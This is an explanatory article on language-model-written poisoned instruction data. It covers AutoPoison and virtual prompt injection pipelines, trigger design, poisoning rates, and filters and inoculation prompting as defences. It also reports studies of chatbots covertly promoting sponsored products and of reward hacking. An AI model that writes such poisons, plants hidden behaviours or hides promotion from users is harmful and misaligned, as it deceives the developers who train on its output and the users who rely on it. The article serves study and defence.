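# Using Language Models to Write Fluent Poisoned Instruction and Response Data

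## What is poisoned instruction data, and who can plant it?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Chat models are vulnerable to this during instruction tuning, when developers train a language model to answer requests by showing it pairs of instructions and good responses. A pair that an attacker made or altered is a poisoned example, and the model that trains on it is the victim model. The planted behaviour may be crude, such as producing gibberish whenever a certain name comes up, or commercially valuable, such as recommending one restaurant chain. Early attackers built poisoned examples by rule or by hand. Since 2023, researchers have shown that another language model can write poisoned examples that read like ordinary questions and answers.

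### Instruction tuning and its loss

A language model fresh from its first training, on a huge body of general text, only continues whatever text it receives. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. To get an answer instead, developers train the model on many pairs like this one:

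- Instruction: What is the capital of France?
- Response: The capital of France is Paris.

The model reads the instruction and predicts the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an instruction *p* and a response made of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₜ, the last being number *T*, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 at its place in the sentence, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the response in the dataset more probable.

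Developers usually sum the loss over the response's tokens and leave out the instruction's, a practice called prompt masking. Otherwise, when a request is long and its answer short, most of the training signal would go to imitating users. Developers still do this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), for example, describes a training run on 200,000 conversations with loss on the assistant's responses alone. The model does read the masked instruction, so it learns which responses belong with which requests.

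An attacker can use the response to control what the model learns to say and the instruction to control when it says it. For example, someone who wants the model to mention a restaurant chain can leave an innocent request for lunch ideas unchanged and replace the answer with a helpful one that recommends the chain.

Instruction tuning also needs little data, so a few examples have considerable influence on the model. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the best-known method for having a language model write poisoned examples. It notes that developers had produced good chat models by tuning on around 10,000 conversations, while the first stage of training takes trillions of tokens.

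### What access the attacker needs

Research on these attacks mostly assumes a weak attacker. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can add about 50 to 500 examples to a much larger training pool but has no access to the model's weights. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) assumes a similarly limited attacker, who can't control the training algorithm or how the model runs afterwards. The attacker can influence the model only through these examples, and ordinary users later encounter the planted behaviour while making ordinary requests.

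Public datasets are the most accessible route for attackers. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it. Attackers can also contribute to volunteer projects, some of which let contributors sign up anonymously. Super-NaturalInstructions, the academic collection that Wan and colleagues poisoned in their experiments, invited submissions from anyone.

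Developers use public data at scale, but often not in the form it was posted. According to the report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model from NVIDIA, the team built its chat data by taking opening prompts from public collections such as WildChat and having another model, GLM-5, write new responses, so a poisoned response in WildChat would not have reached the chat data. For part of its search data, the team kept about 21,700 published records of a model doing research, without regenerating them. It had first removed records whose licences did not allow commercial use, but a licence check does not detect poison.

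The other way to plant poisoned data is to get a job writing it. Developers buy instructions and responses from data vendors, which hire large numbers of people to write them. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"), describes a project at the vendor Mercor in which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, together with ideal answers and grading criteria. Mercor says about 30,000 people work for it each week. A saboteur there would face some obstacles. The worker the article follows had to accept a background check and monitoring software, and other staff later reviewed the work. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train, which makes it hard to target a particular developer. Each task also took hours, so writing a hundred poisoned examples by hand would have taken her several hundred hours.

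*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Futurism, citing an investigation by the magazine *Inc.*, described so much machine-written spam in one programme at the vendor Scale AI that supervisors were advised to screen entries with a detector. Scale AI disputes the account and says its safeguards caught spam before delivery. Both cases reportedly involved laziness or fraud, not poisoning, but they suggest that a hired annotator can at least try to submit text from a language model. The number of dismissals also excludes anyone who did so without being caught.

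A developer could plant a behaviour such as advertising in its own model, and would already have access to the training data. Both *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* and Yan and colleagues mention this possibility.

### Clean-label, when the label is free text

The terms for data poisoning come from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed classes. In that setting, a dirty-label poison is a training example with the wrong label, such as a scathing film review marked "positive". A clean-label poison has a label that a human checker would accept, and the harm comes from the choice of input.

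An open question has no single correct answer to check a response against, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* treats the response itself as the label. It calls a poisoned example clean-label if the response is a meaningful, grammatical answer to its instruction. This definition excludes random words but includes a sound answer about lunch that names a restaurant chain, and it can include a polite refusal with a plausible excuse.

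The two senses differ in whether a developer can remove the poison by replacing the labels or responses. Wan and colleagues note that a clean-label poison against a classifier keeps working even if the victim replaces the labels, because the harm is in the input. With free text the harm is usually in the response, so replacing the response removes it. Some developers do this for reasons unrelated to security. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in its instruction data with GPT-4.1 responses to improve their quality.

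### How researchers measure an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Yan and colleagues use a dataset of 52,000 examples, so a rate of 1% means 520 poisoned examples and 0.1% means 52.

The attack success rate is how often the planted behaviour appears in response to test requests meant to trigger it. If a tester sends the victim model 200 requests for lunch ideas and 90 of the responses name the chain, the rate is 45%. A clean model might name the chain in 4 of its responses to the same requests, which gives a baseline of 2%.

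Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Adding a fifth token with probability 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to about 9.1. One odd word can therefore noticeably raise the perplexity of a short text, but it has less effect in a long response because the loss is averaged over more tokens.

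### Handcrafted poisons

A handcrafted poison is made with a fixed rule or template, not written by a language model. The simplest method inserts a rare word or string into a training text and gives that text the label the attacker wants. The rare word or string becomes the trigger, which sets off the planted behaviour when it appears in a request. For chat models, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* uses two handcrafted attacks as baselines. One inserts the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random point in a clean response. The other replaces the response with a stock apology saying that an AI assistant cannot follow the instruction.

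Wan and colleagues brought poisoning to instruction tuning with a more careful method. Their trigger was a name, "James Bond" in most experiments, and their first goal was to make the victim model judge any text containing it as positive. They took existing training texts, swapped people's names for the trigger by rule, and then had to pick the texts that would teach the association fastest. To see which those are, they considered a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. One training step moves the trigger's weight most when the trigger occurs many times in the text and when the classifier wrongly expects the text to be negative. So they scored each candidate by

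$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{count}(x)) - \mathrm{Norm}(P(\text{positive} \mid x))$$

where count is the number of times the trigger appears, P comes from an instruction-tuned model that the attacker runs, and Norm rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1. A language model ranks the candidates here but writes none of them. For the clean-label version the authors kept to texts with a true positive label, and had to weed out by hand the many high scorers that somebody had mislabelled.

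They placed the chosen examples in five of ten training datasets and tested on thirteen classification tasks the victim model had not been trained on. With 100 dirty-label examples, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Clean-label examples were less effective, with 100 of them producing a rate of 55.6% and 400 producing 77.6%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop, so a developer running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

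Their second goal was to break the model on any task when the trigger appears. The poisoned responses were either a random word or the trigger itself, neither of which would pass as an answer. Repeating the trigger worked better, lowering task scores by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for random words. The victim model often did not repeat the trigger, though. Its outputs averaged two characters, while the correct ones averaged 28. The damage also depended on how widely the poison was spread. Putting 756 poisoned examples in two training tasks did barely more damage than no poison, while spreading the same number over dozens of tasks did a great deal of damage.

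All of these leave marks. A reader who meets "at McDonald's" in the middle of an explanation of photosynthesis will stop, as will one who finds a sentence of loathing filed under "positive". The stock apology is grammatical, but at a poisoning rate of 1% in 52,000 examples it appears 520 times word for word, and a filter that counts duplicates needs nothing cleverer than that. It also has nothing to do with the request it follows. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* compares 5,200 training examples before and after handcrafted poisoning, with perplexity as scored by the language model Vicuna-7B and coherence as the similarity between the numerical representations of two texts:

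| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| With the inserted phrase | 7.38 | 0.58 |
| Stock apology | 8.32 | 0.04 |

The inserted phrase hardly moves coherence, since the rest of the original answer is still there, but it nearly doubles perplexity.

Wan and colleagues tried another kind of filter. They trained a model briefly on the poisoned data, ranked the examples by loss and discarded those with the highest. Dropping 6.3% of the training set removed half of the dirty-label poisons, and after retraining the misjudgement rate fell to 35.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. The filter works because these poisons are mislabelled or were picked for being hard to predict, but it is sensitive to how long the ranking model is trained. When that model was trained for six passes over the data instead of two, they had to discard 53.2% of the training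 set to catch the same half, because by then the model had learned the poisons as well as it had learned the other examples.

### Training data that models already write

An attacker who has a language model write the responses avoids the stray phrases and the repeated template. Signs of machine writing might still expose the responses in a dataset that is supposed to be written by people, and the detector at Scale AI was meant to catch such text. But most instruction data today is not presented as human-written, so being machine-written would not by itself make a response suspicious.

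In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (March 2023) started with 175 instruction-response pairs written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. The model they trained on this data did about as well as text-davinci-003 in a small blind comparison. Alpaca's data became a standard starting point for research, including the poisoning experiments of Yan and colleagues.

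Developers have since come to rely much more on synthetic data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the France example, Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for instruction data, because strong models now write better responses than most people can at scale. Human writers still have a role in the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert puts Alpaca at around 10 million training tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a synthetic collection from 2025, at around 10 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes synthetic data as moving from a niche technique to a core part of how developers train models after the first stage.

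Some training recipes use a lot of model-written text. Half of the 200,000 conversations in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* are synthetic dialogues. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, other models wrote the chat responses, the code solutions and the answers to about 3.7 million mathematics examples. A detector of machine-written text would flag the clean examples in such data along with the poisoned ones.

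## How does a language model write a poisoned response?

An attacker can get a poisoned response from a language model by asking for one. Shu, Wang and colleagues automated this in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* with a pipeline called AutoPoison. The attacker adds a short request to an ordinary instruction, then pairs the model's answer with the original instruction, leaving out the request. Omitting the request hides the attack and teaches the victim model to give such answers to ordinary instructions.

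### The AutoPoison procedure

The attacker needs a dataset of clean pairs and an oracle model, which is the language model that will write the poisoned text. For each pair the attacker wants to poison, the steps are:

1. Take the clean instruction *p* and set its original response aside.
2. Put an adversarial context *c* in front of *p*. This is an extra request, such as an order to mention a certain brand.
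3. Send *c* and *p* together to the oracle model *O* and collect its response *r*.
4. Delete *c* and store *p* with *r* as a training example.

Suppose a clean pair asks for three things to do on a rainy afternoon, and the response suggests a museum, an old film and baking bread. The attacker sends the oracle the same question with a request to include McDonald's. The oracle might then suggest a museum, an old film and lunch at McDonald's. The released example pairs the original question with the new answer and omits the request to include McDonald's.

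Shu and colleagues started with 52,000 instructions and GPT-4's responses to them. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write poisoned responses to 5,200 randomly chosen instructions, then used these to replace between 1% and 10% of the original responses. The models they attacked were mainly from OPT, a family of open models, and had 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate collection.

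One test question asked what a REST API is (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web). The 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on clean data, explained it in a paragraph. The same model trained with 5% poison gave a similar paragraph and added that many companies use REST APIs, "including McDonald's". Both versions got the acronym wrong, so these were weak models.

Other mentions fit less smoothly. A poisoned model put McDonald's at the top of a list of Sweden's most famous companies. When asked for a favourite *Calvin and Hobbes* strip, it made one up in which Calvin talks Hobbes into going to McDonald's. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible chain. The adversarial context called for a mention, not praise, so a real advertiser would not always have got what it wanted.

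The same pipeline can make a model unhelpful. In the over-refusal attack, the adversarial context instructs the oracle to explain why it cannot answer the instruction, and the oracle generates a reason that fits each question. A victim model trained on such pairs refused to name the US state that grows the most pineapples, citing a lack of access to current data, whereas the clean model answered Hawaii. The poisoned model also refused to help with a broken air conditioner because it had no access to the air conditioner. These excuses are weak, but they resemble the limits that chatbots do mention, so a user might not question them.

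To measure this attack, Shu and colleagues counted "informative" refusals, which decline and give a reason, using GPT-3.5-turbo to identify them. To make fewer queries, they first discarded every output without the phrase "as an AI", because all the refusals in the training data contained it. They would therefore have missed any refusal that didn't use that phrase.

### Why the attacker deletes the request

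Write *M*(*r* | *p*) for the probability that the victim model gives to response *r* after reading instruction *p*. Write *O*(*r* | *c*, *p*) for the probability that the oracle writes *r* after reading the adversarial context as well. Training on the poisoned pairs lowers the average of −log *M*(*r* | *p*) over responses that the oracle wrote. Adding and subtracting log *O*(*r* | *c*, *p*) inside the average splits it into two parts:

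$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim O(\cdot \mid c,p)}\left[-\log M(r \mid p)\right] = H\left(O(\cdot \mid c,p)\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(O(\cdot \mid c,p)\,\|\,M(\cdot \mid p)\right)$$

*H* is the entropy of the oracle's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Training the victim model cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the victim's probabilities when the answers follow the oracle's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The loss is therefore lowest when *M*(· | *p*) equals *O*(· | *c*, *p*), which means the victim model answers the instruction alone as the oracle answered the instruction and the request together.

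For example, suppose the oracle names the restaurant chain in 90% of its responses when asked to, and the victim model names it in 2% before training. If we only distinguish responses that name the chain from those that don't, the average loss is 3.523, of which 0.325 is entropy and 3.198 is KL divergence. If the victim model learns to name the chain 90% of the time, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.325.

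Most of the training set is clean, however, which lowers the rate of brand mentions that the model learns. If the attacker poisons a random 5% of instructions and nothing in an instruction shows whether it was poisoned, the best fit is a blend of 95% clean responses and 5% oracle responses. An oracle that complies 90% of the time then contributes mentions to only 4.5% of answers. This roughly agrees with the results of Shu and colleagues, where the brand appeared in fewer than 10% of answers even at a poisoning rate of 10%. They also had the models always pick the most probable next token, which can make a minority behaviour even rarer. By the same reasoning, an attacker who concentrates the poison on one subject raises the rate of mentions the model learns for that subject.

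If the attacker left *c* in the training examples, the same algebra would give *M*(· | *c*, *p*) = *O*(· | *c*, *p*). The victim model would learn to mention the chain when someone asks it to, which an ordinary chat model does anyway. The loss would not directly constrain its answers to *p* alone, which are the ones users see.

### The same method as a developer's tool

Developers were deleting prompts in this way before anyone used the method for poisoning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a prompt that makes a model more helpful, honest and harmless but takes up space the model needs for the conversation. The paper uses context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present when it is not. Training on the text of the prompt would not have the same effect. The paper points out that a model shown the numbers 1 to 63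 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on that list does not immediately predict 64.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) expresses the context distillation objective as the average KL divergence between the original model with the prompt and the new model without it. This is the second term of the equation above, with the developer's prompt in place of the adversarial context. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and the student can read different prompts. In one use, the teacher works through a problem step by step, and the student learns to give the final answer directly.

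AutoPoison is context distillation in which an outsider chooses the context. The attacker is at a disadvantage because the oracle is usually a different model from the victim, and because the victim trains on one sampled response per instruction instead of the oracle's full probabilities, which makes the training signal noisier. An attacker who only contributes data also can't use the recent refinement in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which requires control of the training run. There, the student writes its own responses without the context, and training moves it towards a teacher that has the context.

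Matching the oracle's whole distribution can also pass on more than the words the attacker asked for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to write with affection for a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while answering general questions briefly. They then dropped that instruction and removed every response in which a keyword filter or an LLM judge found a trace of the target. Training on the remaining examples still made other models more likely to name the target as a favourite. With 20,000 examples written by the open model Gemma-3-12B, the success rate for Reagan was 96% on Qwen3-14B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 6% on Gemma-4-12B, against zero for models trained on clean data. Every example in these training sets was poisoned, so the rates are little evidence of what a small contamination would do. The equation describes the direction of training but not how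 far a particular model will move, and here the results ranged from 6% to 96%.

### What happens when the request stays

The most direct comparison of deleting and keeping a request comes from research on reward hacking, where a model games its tests instead of solving the task. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They selected only the solutions without hacks, which left 146 examples, and trained several models on them with the prompt either kept or deleted.

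Every trained model hacked more when the prompt was deleted than when it was kept. With the prompt deleted, GPT-4o hacked more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before training, hacked less. Half of the written reasoning that came with the solutions mentioned the test cases, so the models had some visible traces of the prompt to learn from. The dataset is small, but the two conditions differed only in whether the prompt was deleted, which is the step AutoPoison depends on. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the swap to reduce misbehaviour. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed it.

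In 2025, two groups proposed deliberately keeping such requests in the training data, a method they called inoculation prompting. A developer who suspects that a dataset teaches an unwanted trait adds an instruction asking for that trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they repeated the training on the same data, but with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example, the model answered new questions only in French.

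The trait stays attached to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models against data that would otherwise lead them to identify as Hitler. None of the models did so without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). With the inoculation prompt restored, they did so in 90% of answers, and close paraphrases of the prompt had a similar effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the trait back more strongly when it produces internal activations closer to those the inoculation prompt produces.

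These results fit the derivation but go beyond it. The equation implies that a model trained with *c* present should show the trait when *c* is present, but not that its answers to *p* alone will stay the same, because a model could easily generalise from one case to the other. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

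Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it then inoculated. The two measures correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any hacking from Qwen-2-7B, a model without instruction tuning, yet some still worked as inoculations, so surprise is probably only part of the explanation. Both groups wrote instructions to describe a trait in existing data, so neither restored the actual request behind a set of model-written poisons.

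A developer using inoculation as a defence does not know what the attacker asked for, but Tan and colleagues showed that a rough guess can be enough. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the request, into 6,000 examples of secure code. A model trained on this mixture gave malicious answers whenever the string appeared. A system prompt describing an assistant that turns malicious at "an unusual token" largely prevented this, without naming the string or marking the poisoned examples. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger were much less effective. A developer facing AutoPoison might have to guess that the hidden behaviour is advertising, and perhaps what is being advertised. Neither group tested such a guess.

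Applying inoculation to data that turns out to be clean seems to do little harm. Wichers and colleagues found that it caused no significant loss in task performance, though one of two models became worse at following instructions. Any behaviour that remains after inoculation also matters less when the attack is meant to advertise than when it is meant to be malicious. If a model mentions McDonald's only when someone asks it to, the attack has failed. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some ordinary-looking prompts also brought back misaligned answers, so a developer can't assume that the remaining behaviour will appear only on request.

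### Is model-written text easier to learn?

Shu and colleagues also argue that their method should work because a language model's response already has low entropy according to a language model, so training can raise its probability without much change to the rest of the model's behaviour. But the entropy in the equation is the oracle's, and it doesn't affect which victim model fits best. How much training changes the victim depends on how surprising the response is to the victim. A fluent sentence is mostly unsurprising, so most of its tokens change the weights little. The brand name is more surprising, so it causes most of the change.

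On this reading, fluent text helps more by limiting side effects than by speeding up learning. Later work supports this. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training on model-written answers did less damage to a model's other abilities than training on a dataset's reference answers, which contained more tokens that the model assigned low probability. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that training on reasoning written by GPT-4o caused more forgetting than training on reasoning written by a trained version of the model itself. The model also assigned lower probability to the GPT-4o text. Text from an unrelated oracle may therefore bring only part of the benefit.

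The original experiments can't settle the matter because the clean responses came from GPT-4, so Shu and colleagues were not comparing machine writing with human writing. Their brand-mention responses were also somewhat harder for the scoring model to predict than the clean ones they replaced. They did check whether poisoning harmed the victim model's general ability, but a stronger victim model would have made a better test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, OPT-1.3B scored 25.39% after clean training and 25.36% with 10% of either kind of AutoPoison data. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the clean model had no measurable ability on the test for poisoning to reduce. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of 10, the clean model averaged 2.03 and both poisoned models 2.14.

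### Which oracles, requests and items work

The oracle does not have to be a leading model. When Shu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone could download, the effect on OPT-1.3B was comparable. Working a brand name into an answer is an easy writing task, and models have improved greatly since 2023. Running an open model privately also means that no provider has a record of the attacker's requests.

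The wording of the request makes some difference. For the over-refusal attack, Shu and colleagues tried using the system prompt to give the oracle the role of a cautious assistant. The victim model then gave informative refusals more often than with the simpler request, but still to only a small share of the test questions. Oracles do not always follow the adversarial context, and Shu and colleagues note that an attacker could discard the failures before releasing the data.

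They also tried items other than McDonald's, with the same request and only the name changed:

- "Ristorante Pecorino", a name that rarely appears in general training text but is easy to interpret
- "Snake Emporium", an invented brand with no clear meaning
- a link to a YouTube video

All of these appeared in the victim model's answers, and the invented brand had the largest effect. Shu and colleagues do not explain why. The result does at least show that the attack can work for a brand absent from the victim model's earlier training data, which would matter to a new or fraudulent company.

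The victim model reproduced the video link exactly and described it to suit each question. It recommended the video for planning a first date in San Francisco and for finding out what was on the ballot in Wisconsin. When asked for the three ingredients of Chantilly cream, it listed milk, sugar and sugar, and offered the link as a recipe. An attacker could replace the link with a malicious one, and the model would then direct users to it under various plausible descriptions.

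### Would a safety-trained oracle refuse?

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but a request to mention a restaurant in an answer about rainy afternoons does not look harmful, since people often ask for marketing copy. The oracle receives only one instruction and one odd condition, with no sign that the answer will end up in a training set. The over-refusal request, which asks the model to explain why it can't answer, is even harder to block because declining it also produces a refusal.

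Recent studies of advertising in chatbots test models harder than this, because the promotion works against the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Among recent models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

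Claude 4.5 Opus was also unusual because, without extended reasoning, it recommended the sponsored flight much less often when the prompt specified whose interests to serve, even if it specified the company's. But in a separate test, when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time, and a poisoner needs this kind of undisclosed mention. A model reluctant to overcharge a traveller may still be willing to name a brand, so these rates probably understate how readily the same models would write AutoPoison data.

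In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found that models usually followed instructions to promote a product even when it was harmful. They told the models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe financial distress. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oracle in the original AutoPoison experiments, and GPT-4o mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, so it included warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies put that error below 2%.

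Models will also help hide the promotion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book through a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the chatbot and 22.4% of the time with the search engine. When the researchers instructed the models to conceal their intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected it.

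Refusal may still limit what an attacker can plant. When Draganov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write with affection for Stalin, the data it produced did not work as poison. They suggest that a sufficiently aligned model may refuse to adopt such a persona, but they did not confirm that this was the cause. The attack succeeded in nearly all their other combinations of teacher, student and target, including those with the open model Gemma-3 as the teacher. An attacker could therefore try another teacher if one refuses.

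## How is the planted behaviour confined to one subject?

AutoPoison spreads its poisoned examples across random instructions, so the planted behaviour can appear in answers on any subject. An attacker with a particular target would often prefer a model that behaves normally until someone asks about that target. Users then have little reason to distrust the model, and a developer's general tests are unlikely to cover that subject. Yan and colleagues achieved this by changing which instructions the oracle model answers. They call the attack virtual prompt injection.

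### The virtual prompt

The attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt. The trigger scenario, 𝒳ₜ, is a set of requests with something in common, such as all requests that involve discussing Joe Biden. Nobody could list every such request, so the attacker describes the set in words. The virtual prompt, *p*, is an extra instruction for the victim model to follow on those requests, such as an order to describe Biden negatively. Writing *x* ⊕ *p* for a request *x* with *p* attached, the attacker wants a model *M* that behaves as follows:

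$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a user asks the poisoned model to analyse Biden's health care plan, it answers as a normal model would if the user had also asked it to be negative. The instruction to be negative is not in the user's request or in a hidden system prompt, so someone who inspects the model's input will find nothing wrong.

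The trigger is the subject itself, so ordinary users set off the behaviour by asking about that subject. The later paper *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) uses the name "VPI" for a narrower comparison method, which puts the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" in front of each instruction. Scores on this test measure whether a model has learned a phrase, which is easier than recognising a subject.

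### How the examples are made

The procedure of Yan and colleagues has three steps:

1. A language model writes varied instructions on the subject. They used ChatGPT, which produced twenty at a time from a few sample tasks, with orders to vary the verbs and to mix questions with commands.
2. The attacker attaches the virtual prompt to each instruction, and the oracle answers the two together. The oracle was text-davinci-003, the same model that wrote the clean Alpaca data.
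3. The attacker removes the virtual prompt and stores the original instruction with the answer.

Only the first step differs from AutoPoison. The finished data contains neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the trigger scenario, so the victim model has to learn from the instructions alone which requests call for the behaviour.

The virtual prompts about Biden, OpenAI and abortion were mild instructions to use a subtly more negative (or positive) sentiment where appropriate. When asked about Biden's stance on gun violence, the clean model listed his proposals and described him as a strong supporter of prevention. The poisoned model listed similar proposals, then added that many critics find them insufficient and think he has not done enough. When asked what data OpenAI trains on, the poisoned model listed books, articles and websites, then added that such data is often limited in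 scope. Either of the poisoned model's answers would be hard to object to on its own.

### Results on Alpaca

Yan and colleagues replaced 520 randomly chosen examples, 1% of Alpaca's 52,000, with poisoned ones and tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They tested it on 200 new requests per subject, none of which closely resembled a training instruction. ChatGPT rated each response's sentiment towards the subject from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative.

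| Share of negative answers | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Clean Alpaca, virtual prompt typed into the request | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca with clean answers to the subject's instructions | 0.5% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Alpaca with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| Oracle, virtual prompt typed into the request | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

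The poisoned model followed the prompt more often without seeing it than the clean model did with the prompt in its input. The clean model is weak at following an instruction to be subtly negative, whereas the poisoned model was trained on finished answers from a stronger model, the oracle, and its rates are close to the oracle's. Even the oracle was negative about Biden less than half the time, partly because some questions, such as whom he served under as vice president, leave no room for negativity.

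Yan and colleagues suggest that the victim model was easiest to steer on OpenAI because its earlier training data contained less about OpenAI than about abortion. But the oracle's rates differ just as widely between subjects. It may be easier to write something negative about OpenAI in answer to these questions, in which case the victim model's earlier training explains little of the gap.

Clean Alpaca already gave positive answers about Biden 82.5% of the time, which left less room for positive steering. The attack raised this rate to 93%, and it raised the rate for abortion from 35.5% to 73%.

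Negative steering also reduced the quality of answers on the subject, as judged by GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The oracle's scores fell by similar amounts when it had the virtual prompt, so the slant itself probably caused most of the drop. Scores on 218 general requests hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the attack. Developers can, however, look for low-quality examples in the training data, and a filter that used ChatGPT to grade the examples removed most of the poison in most settings.

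The same method can target a task. In another experiment, the virtual prompt told the model to insert a harmless print statement into any Python code it wrote. The statement appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 Python problems, up from none, and the model solved no fewer problems than before. When given the prompt, the oracle complied 95.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap: the test problems had a different format from the training instructions, the statement could go anywhere in the code, and it was unrelated to the request.

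A developer could also use virtual prompts to improve a model. With a virtual prompt for step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems, Alpaca's accuracy on these problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and its answers to other requests stayed about as good as before.

Much smaller amounts of poisoned data worked for sentiment. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, 26% of answers about Biden were negative. With 52 examples, 40% were negative, and the rate levelled off at around 520 examples. The print statement needed about 260 examples to appear, and it appeared more often as the number rose to about 1,040. Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, after which 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

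### What the comparison with AutoPoison measures

For the AutoPoison row in the table, Yan and colleagues kept the oracle and the virtual prompts but attached the prompts to random Alpaca instructions. This had less effect on all three subjects, and in the Python experiment the print statement never appeared.

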